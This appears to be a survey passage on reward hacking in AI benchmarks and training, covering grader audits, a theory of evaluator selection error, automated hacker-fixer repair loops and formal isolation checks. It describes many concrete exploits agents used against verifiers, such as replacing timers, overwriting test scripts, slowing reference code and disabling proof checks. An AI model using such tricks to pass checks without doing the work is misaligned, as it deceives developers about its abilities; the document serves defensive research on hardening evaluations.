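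Since the faults were deliberate, these rates do not indicate how common such faults are, but the method does show which repairs help. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the mathematics checker's acceptance of wrong answers from 83% to 23%. Adding a test for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance then reduced it to zero.

The same study replayed some of the cases on existing software. The checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether these count as errors depends on the rules of the task. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could interpret only 76 of the 100 submissions, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of them. An audit therefore also needs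 some correct submissions, to show that the evaluator can distinguish them from wrong ones.

Rajan used a related method on 40 scientific tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent must produce results such as fitted measurements or reconstructed maps. A program damaged each task's reference output in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". It produced 780 damaged outputs without using a language model. The graders for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations were missing.

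None of Sonnet 5.5's single attempts had exploited these five tasks. A more persistent agent, told to study the grader and try at least three kinds of attack, scored zero on the four it finished. An attacking agent looks for a shortcut it can carry out, whereas damaging a correct answer also reveals loose tolerances and values the grader never reads. A thorough audit would use both methods.

### Auditors need correctness labels too

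An auditor has to know that a submission is wrong before counting it as an exploit. On another 35 of the SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks, an attack passed the tests, but Rajan's checks could not determine whether the patch was correct.

The first version of Rajan's SWE-bench Verified audit overstated the share of the 49 tasks that accept a wrong patch, reporting 28.5%, a figure that later papers cite. On three of the 14 flagged tasks, the only patches that passed matched the reference fix. The attacking model had been told to write a wrong patch but wrote a correct one. Removing those three from the flagged tasks gives the corrected rate of 22.4%.

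The first version had also found that 134 models passed the flagged tasks about 14 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap is weak evidence for the audit, because randomly chosen tasks produce one that large 8% of the time, and removing the three mistakes reduced it to 7.6 points. A high pass rate can also mean that a task is easy to solve. Running each exploit against the reference fix was a much more reliable check.

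### Measuring how often the worse submission wins

Counting flaws does not show how much harm they will do in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this harm from two measurements of the evaluator.

The first is *selection error*, the chance that an evaluator gives the higher score to the worse of two submissions. It covers pairs that differ in true quality and counts a tie as half an error:

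$$s = P(\text{worse scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie}).$$

Suppose an evaluator gives a good essay 9 points, a mediocre one 9 and a bad one 5. Of the three pairs, two are in the right order and one is tied. A tie counts as half an error, so the selection error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. An evaluator that gives every submission the same score has a selection error of 0.5. Adding the same number of points to every score leaves the selection error unchanged. This makes the measure suitable for best-of-N search and the kind of reinforcement learning in these experiments, because both depend on how candidates compare with one another.

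The second measurement is the average difference between the evaluator's score and the true score. An evaluator is *optimistic* if it scores too high on average and *pessimistic* if it scores too low.

Both measurements require the true score, so Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can calculate it. A set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. A model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all and find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features whose values determine the decision regardless of the other features, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

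The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) with recall (how much of one minimal reason the explanation covers). It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose a request has ten features and only one minimal reason, which consists of two of them. An explanation that cites only those two features scores 1. An explanation that cites all ten has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

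Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the exact evaluator in seven ways. They measured selection error on template explanations that were faithful, incomplete, padded with extra features or wrong in other ways, so the basic audit needed no language model. Afterwards they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that started with a true score of 0.731, against each evaluator for 150 steps.

| Evaluator | Fault | Selection error | Average score | True score after training (first run) |
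|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | Correct | 0.838 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | Too high | 0.667 |
| Recall-only | Does not penalise extra features | 0.132 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 | Too low | 0.821, 0.678, 0.641 |
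| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.030 | Too high | 0.844 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023–0.042 | Too low | 0.875 |
| Model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error and the direction of each average error come from a second audit on the rules used for training. A second run with the exact evaluator reached 0.905, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

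### What training did with each fault

The sufficiency evaluator produced the clearest case of reward hacking. By the end of training, it gave the model an average score of 0.940 on new cases, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features. One explanation cited eight, only three of them relevant, and received a perfect score. The model's answers did not get longer, so monitoring only their length would have missed the change. The recall-only evaluator also rewarded extra citations, and the model exploited it in the same way.

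The outcome-only evaluator failed differently, giving nearly every attempt the same score because nearly every attempt stated the right decision. The training method learns only from differences within a group of attempts, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened learning without favouring any particular exploit. The coarse and outdated evaluators did little or no harm, because they still ranked most explanations correctly.

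The model judge scored the untrained model too high (0.884 against a true 0.731), so the researchers informally expected hacking. But the audit found few ranking errors, and training against the judge worked about as well as training against the exact evaluator. This was a single run with one judge on a narrow reading task, so it is weak evidence about judges of complex work.

Across these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the harm to a simple formula:

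$$\text{harm} \approx \beta \times s \times u.$$

Harm is the true score lost compared with exact training, and $u$ is the share of training steps with any learning signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 in the second audit and $u$ was 0.547. The formula gives a harm of 0.207, and the actual harm was 0.204.

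The difference between the two constants has a plausible explanation. An optimistic evaluator that ranks badly rewards some easy behaviour, such as padding, and training then pushes the model towards it. A pessimistic evaluator withholds reward from good work, which wastes effort but need not make any particular exploit attractive. The researchers recommend erring on the pessimistic side when designers have to choose. That advice makes sense given the risk of hacking, though rejecting valid work also has drawbacks.

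### Which findings replicated

The researchers made this close fit after the training runs had finished, which makes it less impressive. They ran a fairer test by rebuilding the experiment in different software and trying eight configurations, with two models and several training settings.

The replication produced the same four kinds of outcome. The sufficiency evaluator caused harm in all ten runs, and in seven of them the harm exceeded two standard errors. Optimistic evaluators again did more harm for a given selection error, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 originally, although the plausible range for the new estimate is 1.0 to 10.5.

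The amount of harm did not replicate. The sufficiency evaluator originally caused an average loss of 0.218, but in the new runs the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096. For the first of these runs, the formula had predicted a loss of 0.311, but the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights and their numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. Starting with a better-trained model raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087, so a weak model may look safe only because it cannot yet use the loophole.

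A developer can therefore use the audit to predict which evaluators are likely to cause trouble, but not how much. The audit also worked under unusually favourable conditions. The researchers could determine the exact truth only because the task was artificial and small enough to enumerate, and even then "true" meant agreement with a formula they had chosen. When they tested their models on five real access policies, the model that had learned to pad scored highest on that formula, because padding lowers the score only slightly when many features are relevant.

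For most real tasks, a developer would have to estimate selection error from pairs that people have labelled. If the true selection error is 20%, then 100 independent pairs give an estimate with a standard error of four percentage points, which is good enough to compare evaluators. But a sample that small would probably miss the rare exploits that a large search finds. The audit in this study could measure the weakness to padding before any model exploited it only because the template explanations included padded ones.

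### Predicting which tasks will reward errors

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested a similar prediction on MBPP, a real set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model. A problem's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If eight programs pass the original tests and two of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 25%.

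The score predicted well where training would reward suspect programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using the original tests. On problems marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The rank correlation between leakiness and this failure rate was 0.80. Results were similar for two other small models.

The effect on ability was much smaller. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than one trained on the extra tests, and Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit of the gap at 0.75 points. The share of suspect programs did not grow, so they did not take over as Moya and colleagues describe. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong answer before training, and training seems to have kept rewarding those answers without making them more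 common. Larger models or longer training might behave differently.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were wrong under the final rules. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits.

A leakiness audit also requires a stronger set of tests, and a developer who has one could train with it instead. The audit is more useful when the stronger tests are too slow or expensive to run on every training attempt. It needs enough passing programs to be reliable, and hard problems may produce too few. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests and all four also pass the extra ones, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true value could still be as high as 60%.

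## Can the repair be automated as well?

Wang and colleagues used a second coding agent to patch the benchmark that BenchJack had audited. They gave the agent BenchJack's list of flaws and its working exploit. BenchJack then audited the patched version and tried to build a new exploit.

On almost all of the ten benchmarks, the first patch reduced the original exploit's success rate to nearly zero. A developer who reran only that exploit would have thought the problem was solved. But in the new audit, only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The worst cases were benchmarks with risky designs that a code patch could not undo, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process.

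Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of patching and re-auditing on the four benchmarks where the first patch had held up: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld (a set of desktop-computer tasks). The share of exploitable tasks fell with each round, ending at zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two. The researchers credit strong isolation and deterministic scoring in the original designs. That is plausible, but they picked these four after seeing that patches worked on them, and SWE-bench Pro's main flaws had included poor isolation.

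The zeros mean only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and the procedure has no step that checks whether honest solutions still pass.

### How many tasks need repair

BenchJack's main exploits worked on whole benchmarks at once. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for loopholes in individual tasks. They told three models to pass tasks without solving them, and hid the verifiers from the models. The tasks came from five collections for command-line agents, including SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, and two versions of Terminal-Bench. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round of attacks on the most likely candidates, the researchers confirmed exploits for 331 tasks, including 14 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

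Two later papers by overlapping teams give other totals for what appears to be the same audit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues) reports 409 out of 1,860, or 22%, including 47 of those 89.

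The denominators differ because some tasks appear in more than one collection, and the larger total counts them twice. This explains little of the gap, since 323 out of 1,860 is still only 17%. The rest comes from the four collections other than SETA, which have 85 hackable tasks in one paper and 171 in the other. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA and report the same 3,632 successful exploits by the same three models. Neither explains how the same number of exploits could cover so many more tasks. The true figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of three.

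The audit also revealed two patterns that matter for repair. First, a single task often has several loopholes. In one SETA task, an agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, some started a dummy process that looked like the display server, and some replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected three. Blocking any one of these leaves the other two. Second, the same tricks, such as replacing system programs or reading unprotected answer files, recur across many tasks.

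### Attack, patch and check

Zhong and colleagues designed their *hacker-fixer loop* around these two patterns. It uses three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and later attempts can draw on summaries of the failed ones. If all three fail, the loop labels the task robust against this hacker and stops.
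2. The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the tests or the environment. It cannot change the task's instructions. If it concludes that the hacker really solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

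The hacker then attacks the patched version, for up to ten rounds. The solver is included because a hacker and a fixer alone would push the verifier towards rejecting everything.

In a real evaluation or training run, the agent usually cannot read the verifier. Zhong and colleagues show the hacker the verifier's source code anyway, so that it can target specific checks. This is part of *weak-to-strong hardening*, a strategy in which developers use a weaker model to prepare an evaluator for stronger ones. The extra information makes up for the weaker model's lack of skill. The resulting repairs should still work against attackers who cannot see the source, because fixing a loophole blocks it regardless of how it was found. The hacker loses access to the source after eight rounds, so that the last rounds test the verifier under realistic conditions.

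On one KernelBench task, hackers used a particular exploit only when they had the source code. The benchmark asks a model to write a kernel, a program for a graphics processor, that computes the same result as a reference program but faster. The score is the reference's running time divided by the submission's, so an attacker can raise it by slowing the reference down. One hacker found the reference program in memory and made it do useless multiplications before each timing, which gave a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with the source code used this trick twice on that task. None of the 49 attempts without the source code used it, although the idea requires only knowing how speedup is calculated.

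The loops for different tasks also share repairs through a repository called the *defense pool*. All KernelBench tasks use the same evaluation code, so a submission that replaces Python's timer with one that always returns zero gets an infinite speedup on every task. Without the pool, each task's fixer would have to write the same repair. Fixers have instructions to add only repairs that do not depend on a particular task. When new repairs appear in the pool, the other loops skip an attack and have their fixers merge them. No loop may skip two attacks in a row, because it might then never look for its own task's weaknesses.

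In the KernelBench run, 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the pool. The final verifier for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

### KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, acted as both hacker and fixer on 100 KernelBench tasks. To test the final verifier, Zhong and colleagues took 15 exploits from public reports and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro write 133 attacks based on them. An attack succeeded if the verifier reported at least a 12-fold speedup. The success rate was 62% against the original verifier and zero against the final one. For attacks written without hints, it fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

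These zeros come from one task, multiplying square matrices, which the researchers chose because the verifier is the same for all tasks. They generated the attacks once and rescored the same programs against each version of the verifier. That is a fair test for an attacker that never receives its score, but a model in reinforcement learning does receive its scores and can adapt to them. The hacker inside the loop was also still finding new exploits when the run ended.

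Terminal-Bench was harder to secure because its tasks and verifiers vary much more. On 77 tasks, the researchers tested eight published exploits that tamper with the software that runs the tests, for example by replacing Python with a program that prints fake results. Hardening reduced their success rate only from 50% to 39%. The most effective exploit left a program running in the background that overwrote the test script when it appeared. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and still worked in 73% after. The success rate of attacks without hints fell further, from 39% to 17%.

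Meanwhile, the legitimate solve rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 65%. The loop therefore cut honest solves by about as many percentage points as it cut documented attacks. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. This blocked programs that falsely reported success, but it also rejected valid solutions that changed the function being optimised, for example by adding a common penalty against overfitting.

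The solver missed such losses because it attempted each patched task only once. A patch that rejects one valid solution in ten will pass a single check nine times in ten. If three such patches reject solutions independently, together they reject about 27% of valid solutions.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the Terminal-Bench loop without each of its two additions. The original rates here pool three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

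| Version of the loop | Documented attacks that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Full loop | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |
| No shared repairs | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Source hidden from hacker | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |

The version that blocked the most attacks also rejected the most honest work. Hiding the source preserved nearly all honest solutions, but documented attacks then succeeded slightly more often than on the original verifiers, an increase that could be chance. The success rate rose more, from 43% to 51%, when the researchers counted only attacks that a model judge confirmed as exploits. They suspect that the fixers had added scripts that gave these exploits more to tamper with, while the hackers had never tried the exploits.

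### A verifier that rejected every honest solution

The KernelBench result depended on a correction that the researchers made after the loop ended. To save time, they had replaced the solver with KernelBench's own reference solution, which they reran against every patch. Honest submissions usually load their GPU code through a function called load_inline, as the task's instructions show, but the reference solution never calls it.

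Some exploits examined the running verifier with Python's tools for inspecting which functions are active, so the fixers disabled those tools. But load_inline uses the same tools to find the file it has to compile, so submissions that used load_inline stopped working. The reference solution still passed, and the loop kept the patch.

The original verifier accepted 98% of 49 honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% of 50 from Claude Opus 4.7. After five rounds, the repaired verifier accepted none. In round 11, a fixer that was merging shared repairs tested a small honest solution that used load_inline. The solution failed, so the fixer narrowed the restriction that had blocked it. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's solutions and 22% of Opus's. But fixers on other tasks had not run this test, and in the next two rounds the loop merged their broader restriction back in. The final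 verifier blocked every test attack but also rejected all 99 honest solutions.

A second restriction explains why Opus still did badly in round 11. A fixer had made the verifier run each timing in a new thread to stop submissions from leaving work running in the background. Opus's programs often opened their own connection to Nvidia's matrix library during the first run, and that connection did not work in the next thread. Gemini's programs mostly used the connection provided by PyTorch, the software library they ran in.

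After the run, the researchers showed Gemini 3 Flash the final verifier and an honest solution the verifier had rejected, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the solution pass. The model removed both restrictions in one call. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the test attacks. The fall from 62% to zero, with honest solutions still accepted, applies to this corrected version.

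The same edit would have been a mistake earlier in the run. Applying it to the verifier from round 5 raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints from zero to 61%. At that point the restrictions that blocked honest work were also blocking most of the attacks. By round 8, other repairs stopped those attacks, so removing the restrictions did no measurable harm.

Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, advises developers to rerun the normal solution after every fix, because a fix can make a task impossible. The loop did this on KernelBench, but it was not enough, because a single solution tests only its own approach.

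### Separate grading and stricter checks

Zeng and colleagues later revised the loop. When they tested the first version on Terminal-Bench, the verifier ran in the container where the agent had worked, so fixers had to defend the tests against every program and file the agent might have changed. The revised system first moves grading into a fresh container. It runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, records which files change, and uses this record to list the files the grader needs, called the *output specification*. It allows only those files into the grading container.

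The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. This can let an exploit through, because the folder may contain altered tests as well as the solution. The fixer can therefore edit both the list and the verifier.

A patch then must pass three checks. First, a reviewing model rejects patches that weaken the tests or change what counts as completing the task. Next, the system replays a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a new solver attempts the task from its original instructions, without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. If the solver passes and the system can replay its solution, that solution is added to the collection. If a patch fails any check, the fixer gets the evidence and can try again.

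The new solver can catch errors that the replays miss. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer cut the list of files down to the expected outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The new solver had split its program into two files, one of which was not on the list, so its solution failed. The fixer added that file to the list and kept its new tests, and all 12 solutions then passed.

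GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then made three attempts per task under each condition. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help that succeed | Attacks with documented exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's source |
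|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Grading in a separate container stopped most of the documented exploits, which tamper with the programs that run the tests. After that, attackers given these exploits as hints did worse than attackers given no hints, perhaps because the hints led them to try methods that no longer worked. Separation barely affected attackers who could read the verifier, because they could submit files that passed its checks without doing the task, and such files pass in a new container too.

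The loop then made such attacks harder, but 63% of attempts still succeeded, and on 72% of the tasks at least one of three attempts did. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with the source fell from 82% to 49%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83% to 40%. The rate at which each of the three models solved the tasks honestly changed by at most two percentage points.

The 12% figure applies to an agent that knows nothing about its verifier. But many benchmarks publish their tests, and a model may have seen them in training or be able to find them online. A model in training can also learn about the checks from its scores. The 63% figure is a better guide for those cases, though it may be too pessimistic, since these attackers had the exact code and were told to exploit it.

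The results were less even on other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Zeng and colleagues combined separate grading with a timer that runs outside the submission's process. This alone reduced the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without help from 93% to 3%, and the loop removed the rest. With the source, Opus 5 still succeeded in 81% of attempts after hardening. On 155 SETA tasks, its success rate fell from 90% to 35% without help and from 99% to 74% with the source. Some over-restriction also returned on SETA, where the legitimate solve rate fell from 95% to 90% for Opus 5 and from 93% to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

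Zeng and colleagues also restricted the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to those that Luna could both solve and exploit, so honest solutions were available for the replays. Harder tasks would provide fewer honest solutions, so a fixer could block valid approaches without any check failing.

### Repeated and one-off repair

Zeng and colleagues also tested the simpler approach of fixing everything at once, because it takes less computing than repeating the attack and the repair. After separating the grading, they ran up to 45 attacks on each task, collected up to 15 successful ones, and had the fixer write a single repair against all of them. They tested both approaches with and without the three checks. The table again shows results for Opus 5, along with the cost of the AI models that did the hardening.

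| Repair after separate grading | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help that succeed | Attacks with the source that succeed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% | – |
| One-off, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% | $0.24 |
| One-off, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% | $0.24 |
| Repeated, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | $1.45 |
| Repeated, without checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% | $2.08 |

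With the checks, one-off repair reduced honest solves by less than 1 percentage point and repeated repair by about 3. Without them, the losses were 11 and 23 points. The checks matter more when repair is repeated, because each round gives the fixer another chance to block something valid. Repeated repair with checks did better than one-off repair without them on every measure except cost. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from the extra computing, because they did not give the two approaches equal budgets.

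One task shows that a single repair can leave other loopholes open. The agent had to fix a calculation in Astropy, a software library for astronomy. The first exploit was to submit altered tests along with the solution, so the fixer allowed only one file to be transferred and added its own tests. The hacker then replaced a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library, with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, but the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, so the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks fabricated answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early.

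The one-off repair also added new tests, but it still relied on NumPy's comparison function. That weakness mattered only once the easier exploit no longer worked. With access to the source code, Opus 5 succeeded in all three attacks on the version repaired once and in none of three on the version repaired repeatedly.

The benefit of further rounds shrank quickly. Opus 5's success rate with the source fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The last five rounds removed about 0.8 percentage points each. Even at that rate, reaching zero would take about 80 more rounds, and each patch would put more honest solutions at risk.

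The loop worked less well when any one of three components was removed. With the full loop, Opus 5's success rate with access to the verifier's source ended at 63%. It ended at 91% when Luna could not see the source, 87% when the fixer could not edit the list of transferred files, and 93% without separate grading.

The three checks overlap more. Honest attempts passed 91.2% of the time with all three in place, 87.6% without the replays, 91.5% without the new solver and 93.5% without the patch review. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The replays seem to protect honest work the most. The new solver helped in individual cases, but removing it did not lower the average.

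### When the hacker gives up

The loop stops early and labels a repaired task robust if the hacker fails against it three times in a row. One KernelBench task shows that this label guarantees little. The submission had to compute averages over a large array, and GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the weaker models, hardened the task.

The first attack overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. The second read the reference answers from disk, and the third modified the reference program. After the fixer blocked these, the hacker returned correct results during the correctness checks and zeros during timing. The fixer then made the verifier check every timed result. Every timed run used the same input, so the hacker computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer responded by giving each run a new input.

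All five repairs passed the replays and a new solve. The next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work. The timer measured only the GPU, so the submission appeared extremely fast.

Automated repair is cheap even with repeated rounds. At $1.45 a task, hardening all 409 tasks in the larger count would cost about $600, although this price leaves out some of the judging and reviewing. So far, benchmark maintainers have mainly used automation to find loopholes. The official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks. Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult tasks from the agent-benchmark framework Harbor, is hardened through repeated automated audits, with reviewers making the fixes.

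## What can isolation and formal checking guarantee?

On Terminal-Bench, moving the grading into a fresh container stopped most documented exploits before anyone patched the tests. This supports the more general argument that many loopholes exist because the agent controls something the evaluator relies on, so developers should change what the agent controls instead of blocking exploits one at a time.

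*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument with a case from Terminal-Bench 3. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose *kernel*, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off the kernel's check. The verifier ran in its own isolated environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but still gave the submission full marks.

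A developer could ban that setting, but another agent might find a different one, because the agent's submission can still configure the check. To fix this underlying fault, the developer would let the agent supply only the proof and have the evaluator control every setting.

### Six structural conditions and one semantic condition

Zheng and colleagues built BenchShield, a system that checks whether a benchmark run stayed within its intended boundaries. It divides every run into the same six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, scoring, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback. Six structural conditions cover who can see or change what and how the system handles failures, and a seventh, semantic condition covers what the result means.

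| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Observation: the agent cannot see protected information | A project's stored history contains the fix |
| Authority: the agent cannot change what the evaluator owns | A program deletes the target outputs |
| Handoff: only declared files pass from the agent to scoring | The test software loads an extra settings file that the agent added |
| Score source: the score comes from the evaluator's own output | The evaluator reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
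| Failure handling: a crash, timeout or malformed result counts as a failure | The grading code crashes, and later code accepts the missing score |
| Release and reset: logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected and do not affect later runs | Feedback on one attempt shows the hidden tests to the next |
| Meaning: the accepted result is what the task intended | A scheduler handles one transaction out of 100 |

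Zheng and colleagues wrote the structural conditions in TLA+, a language that describes a system as sequences of states, and used a program to search those sequences for violations. With every protection on, no sequence should break a condition. At least one honest run must still be able to finish, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would pass. With a protection turned off, the search should find an example of the resulting violation.

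These checks apply to the model, which leaves out individual files and network messages. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a correct design does not guarantee correct code. BenchShield therefore also needs evidence that the real containers and permissions behave as the model assumes.

### Finding exposed paths before a run

Before any agent runs, BenchShield reads the task's files and its environment's configuration, and uses them to build a graph of what can read, change or run what. It then traces four things through the graph: the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. If one of them can reach a point where it would break a condition, BenchShield reports the path. In the Lean task, the path runs from the agent, through the file it may submit, to the rebuild that determines the score.

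Some facts require interpretation, such as whether a setup file contains an answer, so language models label these files. Their labels can add paths to the graph but cannot remove any that the program found.

To test this search, Zheng and colleagues needed runs with known exploits. They selected 456 from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and three people reviewed each one. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 (69%). That percentage is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose the runs and included some in which someone had prompted the agent to look for exploits.

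The selected runs better show how exploits develop. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the agents that used planted solution files often used them much earlier, perhaps because a planted folder is easy to notice. Many exploits combined several failures. In the most common combination, seen 24 times, the agent gained control of something the evaluator owned and then used it to supply the score. Fixing either failure would have stopped the exploit.

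The researchers then ran BenchShield and BenchJack on the same task files with the same model, Claude Opus 5. The table shows the share of known exploits that each system found over five trials. A system was credited with the complete route if it identified every condition the exploit broke, and with the exact channel if it also named the means the agent used.

| Benchmark | Complete route, BenchJack | Complete route, BenchShield | Exact channel, BenchJack | Exact channel, BenchShield |
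|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |

BenchShield was also cheaper, at $2.05 per task on Terminal-Bench 3 compared with $5.91 for BenchJack. But the comparison used BenchShield's own categories, and the researchers had to translate BenchJack's findings into them. They also switched off the stage in which BenchJack builds a working exploit. The percentages measure recall, so they don't show how many of the reported paths were false alarms. To repair a task, a developer also needs to know the exact channel, and BenchShield missed more than half of the exact channels on Terminal-Bench 3.

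### Checking what an agent did

A task can have a loophole that a particular agent never uses. In one Terminal-Bench task, agents had to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent received full marks for writing a program that inferred this from the records. Another also received full marks after downloading a public copy of the hidden answers and converting it to the required format.

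BenchShield tries to distinguish such runs using records from the machine that hosts the test, which the agent does not control. These records show which files reached the scoring stage and where the score came from. BenchShield combines them with the agent's logged commands to give one of four verdicts: the run passed the checks, the task had an exposed path but the agent did not use it, the agent used or attempted a forbidden path, or the evidence was insufficient.

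Zheng and colleagues tested these verdicts on 144 runs. BenchShield gave no verdict on 18 of them and was right on 121 of the other 126, or 96%. Its accuracy falls to 84% if the runs without a verdict count as errors. It wrongly flagged three honest runs and classified two exploits as unused paths, but it never certified an exploit as clean. The test also included 34 easy cases, in which the task's own reference solution ran in a safe environment.

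A model that read only transcripts was 36% accurate on a separate sample of 40 runs. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so this was an unusually weak detector. GPT-5 did much better as a judge in *EvilGenie*, so the gap between 96% and 36% probably exaggerates the value of the host's records. But the records do show things a transcript doesn't, such as whether an altered file reached the grader.

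The structural check needs no language model and takes less than two minutes. Adding the models that interpret the evidence raises the cost to $5 to $10 per run.

### What isolation leaves open

Zheng and colleagues also asked which exploits standard isolation would have made impossible. They considered six mechanisms, each used alone, for the 178 task packages in which they had found an exploit.

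| Mechanism | Exposed tasks it secures |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for grading | 82–95% for observation, authority, handoff and score source |
| Hiding the verifier's files until grading | Nearly as many as separate grading for observation |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half for observation and authority |
| Making task files read-only | A third for authority |
| Restricting low-level system operations | 2% |
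| Blocking the network | 2% |

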